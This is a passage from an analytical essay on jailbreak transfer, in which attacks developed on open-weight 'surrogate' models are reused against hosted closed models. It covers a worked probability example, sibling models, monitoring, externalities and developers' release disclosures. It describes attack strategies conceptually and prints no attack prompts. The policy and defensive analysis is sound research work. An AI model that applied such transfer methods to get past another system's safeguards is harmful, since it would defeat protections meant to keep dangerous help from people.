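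A sixth surrogate helps only when the other five have failed, which has a probability of 0.590. If it also has a 10% chance of success, it adds 0.590 × 0.10, or 5.9 percentage points. If it is a sibling of the hosted model and has a 40% chance, it adds 0.590 × 0.40, or 23.6 points.

Real surrogates are unlikely to be independent. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. Inkling and Kimi may therefore share weaknesses, and an attacker who has failed with one may well fail with the other. In the extreme case, all the ordinary surrogates succeed or fail together, and attackers succeed 10% of the time whether they have one or six.

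Attackers' chance of success in the invented example, with the increase over the five existing surrogates in brackets:

| Newly published model | Surrogates independent | Ordinary surrogates succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Another ordinary surrogate | 46.9% (+5.9 points) | 10.0% (+0) |
| A sibling, independent of the others | 64.6% (+23.6 points) | 46.0% (+36.0 points) |

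The more alike the existing surrogates are, the less another ordinary one adds. A sibling of a hosted model adds more in that case, provided it has weaknesses the others lack. A company that publishes a model unrelated to any hosted one can therefore argue convincingly that the model adds little. Google can't rely on that argument for Gemma, or Meta for Muse Glimmer, without first showing that a sibling is no better than other surrogates.

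The 40% is an assumption, and the evidence for it is mixed. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer better between similar models, and the image attacks in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* worked better when developed on chosen surrogates than on random ones. But attacks rarely transferred between generations of Gemma.

The example treats success as all or nothing, although a jailbreak that yields a rude joke matters far less than one that yields a working weapon design. It leaves out the time and money attackers spend on each surrogate, jailbreaks that need no surrogate, and the provider's ability to block an attack after discovering it. One surrogate may also work against several companies' models, which would increase the harm. The example includes only attackers, although defenders can use the new model too.

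It does show how small risks accumulate. If companies had published the five independent surrogates one at a time, the releases would have added 10.0, 9.0, 8.1, 7.3 and 6.6 percentage points to attackers' chance of success, for a total of 41.0%. Each company could honestly have called its own contribution modest, and the last could have called its own the smallest yet. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases can compound, and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. None of the release documents covered so far describes such a review for transfer.

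Withers told NTIA that the impact of publishing a particular model's weights eventually diminishes as more capable models appear. If a model's usefulness as a surrogate for attacking closed models diminishes in the same way, a developer worried about transfer might only need to delay the release, for example until it has retired the related model it hosts.

Kapoor and colleagues didn't intend their method to settle release decisions alone. It doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, can't cover dangers that nobody has foreseen, and doesn't make companies cooperate. For transfer, the need for cooperation is a serious obstacle, because the publisher has the new surrogate and another company usually has the model that attackers want to reach. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls measuring marginal risk "extremely difficult",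 even with good forecasts of what models can do.

### Attacks often fail to transfer, and hosted services have other defences

A developer could reasonably doubt that transfer is dependable enough to affect a release. Depending on the method, jailbreaks may transfer for most requests or almost none. Hosted services also have filters and monitoring, which an attacker encounters only when using the service itself.

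However, attackers don't need most of their attempts to work. Suppose each prompt that works on a surrogate has an independent 2% chance of working on the hosted model. An attacker with 35 such prompts then has about an even chance that at least one will work. With good monitoring, the provider may notice the failed attempts, so monitoring is probably a stronger reason to discount transfer than a low success rate. Filters may offer less protection if attackers can study something similar, as they can with gpt-oss-safeguard. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) cites some evidence that attacks on a model are more successful when attackers have access to its guardrails.

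Unreliable transfer would also be easy to report. A developer could compute attacks on its open model, try them on its hosted model and publish the low success rate without helping attackers. Microsoft did something similar when it wrote that attack strings developed on Phi-3 didn't work on Phi-4.

### Other companies bear most of the harm

When ordinary software has a security flaw, the people who run the software are usually the ones harmed, so they have a reason to fix it. Zingg and colleagues point out that, by contrast, someone who uses a jailbroken model to plan an attack harms people who may never have used the model, and does not want it fixed. With transfer, the publisher of the surrogate is even further removed from the harm, because the attacker gets the dangerous help from another company's product.

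Economists call this an externality, a harm that a decision imposes on people who have no part in it. Companies tend to give too little weight to such harms unless they are forced to consider them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) says that developers might not voluntarily adopt standards for risk assessment and model sharing, and recommends that governments enforce them through measures such as liability law, licensing and fines.

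But publishers do study some harms that fall mostly on outsiders. OpenAI put a great deal of effort into estimating the risk that gpt-oss would help someone carry out a biological attack, even though most of the victims would have no connection to the company. Whether publishers study a risk may depend more on who would be blamed than on who would be harmed. The public would hold OpenAI responsible for a weapon designed with gpt-oss, but would probably see a jailbreak of Gemini as Google's failure even if the attacker had developed it on gpt-oss. Few people would learn which surrogate the attacker had used.

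### Developers may weigh transfer in private

Companies have no general duty to explain why they released a model in a particular form. In a comment that NTIA quotes, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested asking developers directly about their models' performance and release strategies, but added that the developers might lack "the will or obligation" to answer.

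Documents published at launch can understate how much a company considered, as Inkling's model card did. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, remarked that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies. About two weeks later, Thinking Machines explained its reasoning much more fully in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, but that account doesn't mention transfer as a risk either.

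Staged releases create more opportunities for private testing. Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing dual-use risks. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The partners could have used that period to check whether attacks on GLM-5.3 worked on other companies' hosted models, but Tse and colleagues don't say what the partners tested.

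Security is a good reason to withhold the details of such a test but a weaker reason to say nothing, because a developer could report that it had considered transfer without naming the most vulnerable product or describing an attack. OpenAI and Meta do roughly this with their tests for biological weapons, publishing the general results but not the dangerous answers.

### Should transfer count against publishing weights?

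Seger and colleagues do make this argument. In a section on how open weights help malicious users, they describe the study by Zou and colleagues and conclude that "open-sourcing one model can expose the vulnerabilities of others". This is a small part of their case for keeping some highly capable future models closed, at least at first. Their main reason is that people could use these models to cause extreme harm. In their summary of recommendations, they tell developers to consider how someone might fine-tune or otherwise amend a model, but don't ask them to test whether attacks on it also work on other models.

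Seger and colleagues also wrongly name Llama 2 among the models used to develop the attacks, as the Center for AI Safety had. NTIA's *Public Safety* cites them in a footnote about "a method discovered to jailbreak Meta's Llama 2", so a misleading account of the experiment reached an official report. The agency is still right, more generally, that experiments on open weights can reveal ways to exploit proprietary models, because open models are easier to manipulate and can resemble closed ones.

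Google and Meta had cited the study only in favour of openness. NTIA later used it to raise transfer as a risk, but gave that risk little weight. It chose to examine two other dangers in detail, weapons and hacking.

Zingg and colleagues, a team at ETH Zurich, make the most forceful recent version of this argument. They write that openness may reduce the safety "of all models", not only the one whose weights are public, because attacks sometimes transfer even to unrelated models. They conclude that open weights currently favour attackers, partly because nobody has a quick, dependable way to repair a language model, and partly because attackers can keep using a vulnerable copy after the developer has fixed the model. The second reason doesn't apply when the target is a hosted model, because the provider can replace it for everyone. The case against open weights is therefore somewhat weaker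 for transfer than for direct misuse.

The same paper also offers some support for the view that open models help defenders more. Zingg and colleagues note that attacks without access to weights already succeed often, and that much of what researchers know about the weaknesses of closed models began as work on open ones. Kolter and Fredrikson defended openness on that ground in 2023.

Defenders may even be able to use transfer to block jailbreaks. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example in which a jailbreak generated against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also worked on a model with 125 million parameters. It raises the question of whether providers could exploit this. If jailbreaks for a large model often work on a tiny one too, a provider could test each prompt on the tiny model first and block those that produce an unsafe answer.

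Seger and colleagues judge which side gains more by using questions from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe on whether publishing AI research does more to help or to prevent misuse. Publication helps attackers less if they could have obtained the same knowledge anyway. It helps defenders more if many people are available to look for fixes, the fixes work, and they reach users easily. Fixes to hosted models reach users easily but are seldom complete. Whether attackers could have obtained the knowledge anyway depends on how many comparable surrogates are available, which again makes siblings the hardest releases to defend.

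The defensive benefits may not require full publication. Thinking Machines suggests giving vetted safety researchers access to a model's internals before a wider release, and Seger and colleagues also favour structured access for researchers and auditors. This would let outsiders search for attacks that transfer while the developer can still change its plans. But the developer would choose who gets access, whereas Zou and colleagues needed nobody's permission to study Vicuna.

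### Which explanations fit the record?

An argument for ignoring transfer can be good without being the reason developers ignored it. Comparing companies in different positions gives some idea of their actual reasons.

Publishers may have little incentive to consider transfer when other companies bear the harm. That may have influenced Meta when it sold no closed model, but it can't fully explain why transfer is so seldom given as a reason. If it did, publishers with a hosted product at risk should have been more concerned. Google with Gemma, OpenAI with gpt-oss and Meta with Muse Glimmer all had such products, yet they said no more about transfer than Nvidia or xAI. Companies whose products suffered from other people's surrogates should also have complained. OpenAI didn't do so in its 2024 comment to NTIA, although it had good reason to and no recent open language model of its own to defend.

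The unreliability of transfer does not explain well why developers seldom gave it as a reason, because they already treated it as unimportant before the long series of weak results on newer models. When they wrote to NTIA in early 2024, the best-known evidence was still the 2023 study, in which attacks built on small open models succeeded against GPT-3.5 on most requests. Some developers may have had private measurements, but among the publishers of open weights, only Microsoft reported a test of attacks computed on one of its models and tried on another.

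It's harder to tell whether developers relied on the existence of other surrogates. Google, OpenAI and Thinking Machines all argued that a release would add little to what people could already download, so they clearly accept this reasoning. But they applied it to the new model's capabilities, and none of them published a comparison of surrogates. They also didn't discuss transfer to sibling models, where the argument is weakest, just as other publishers didn't discuss transfer to unrelated models.

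Concern about fine-tuning is the explanation with the most direct support, because OpenAI and Thinking Machines both tested for it and cited the results in explaining their decisions. It also fits the methods developers use. The lists of risks from Google in 2024 and from Tse and colleagues in 2026 leave out transfer, as do the seven kinds of misuse that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed. A developer that works through such a list and tests what its own model can do will produce a long, careful safety report without trying an attack on a second model. This explanation applies only to open weights. In closed launches such as Fable 5, developers have less need to know which surrogate an attacker used, as long as they can block the attack.

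The record does not rule out that companies considered transfer privately. A company could have published the same documents whether it tested transfer and found nothing, found a problem and quietly fixed its hosted model, or never considered the question.
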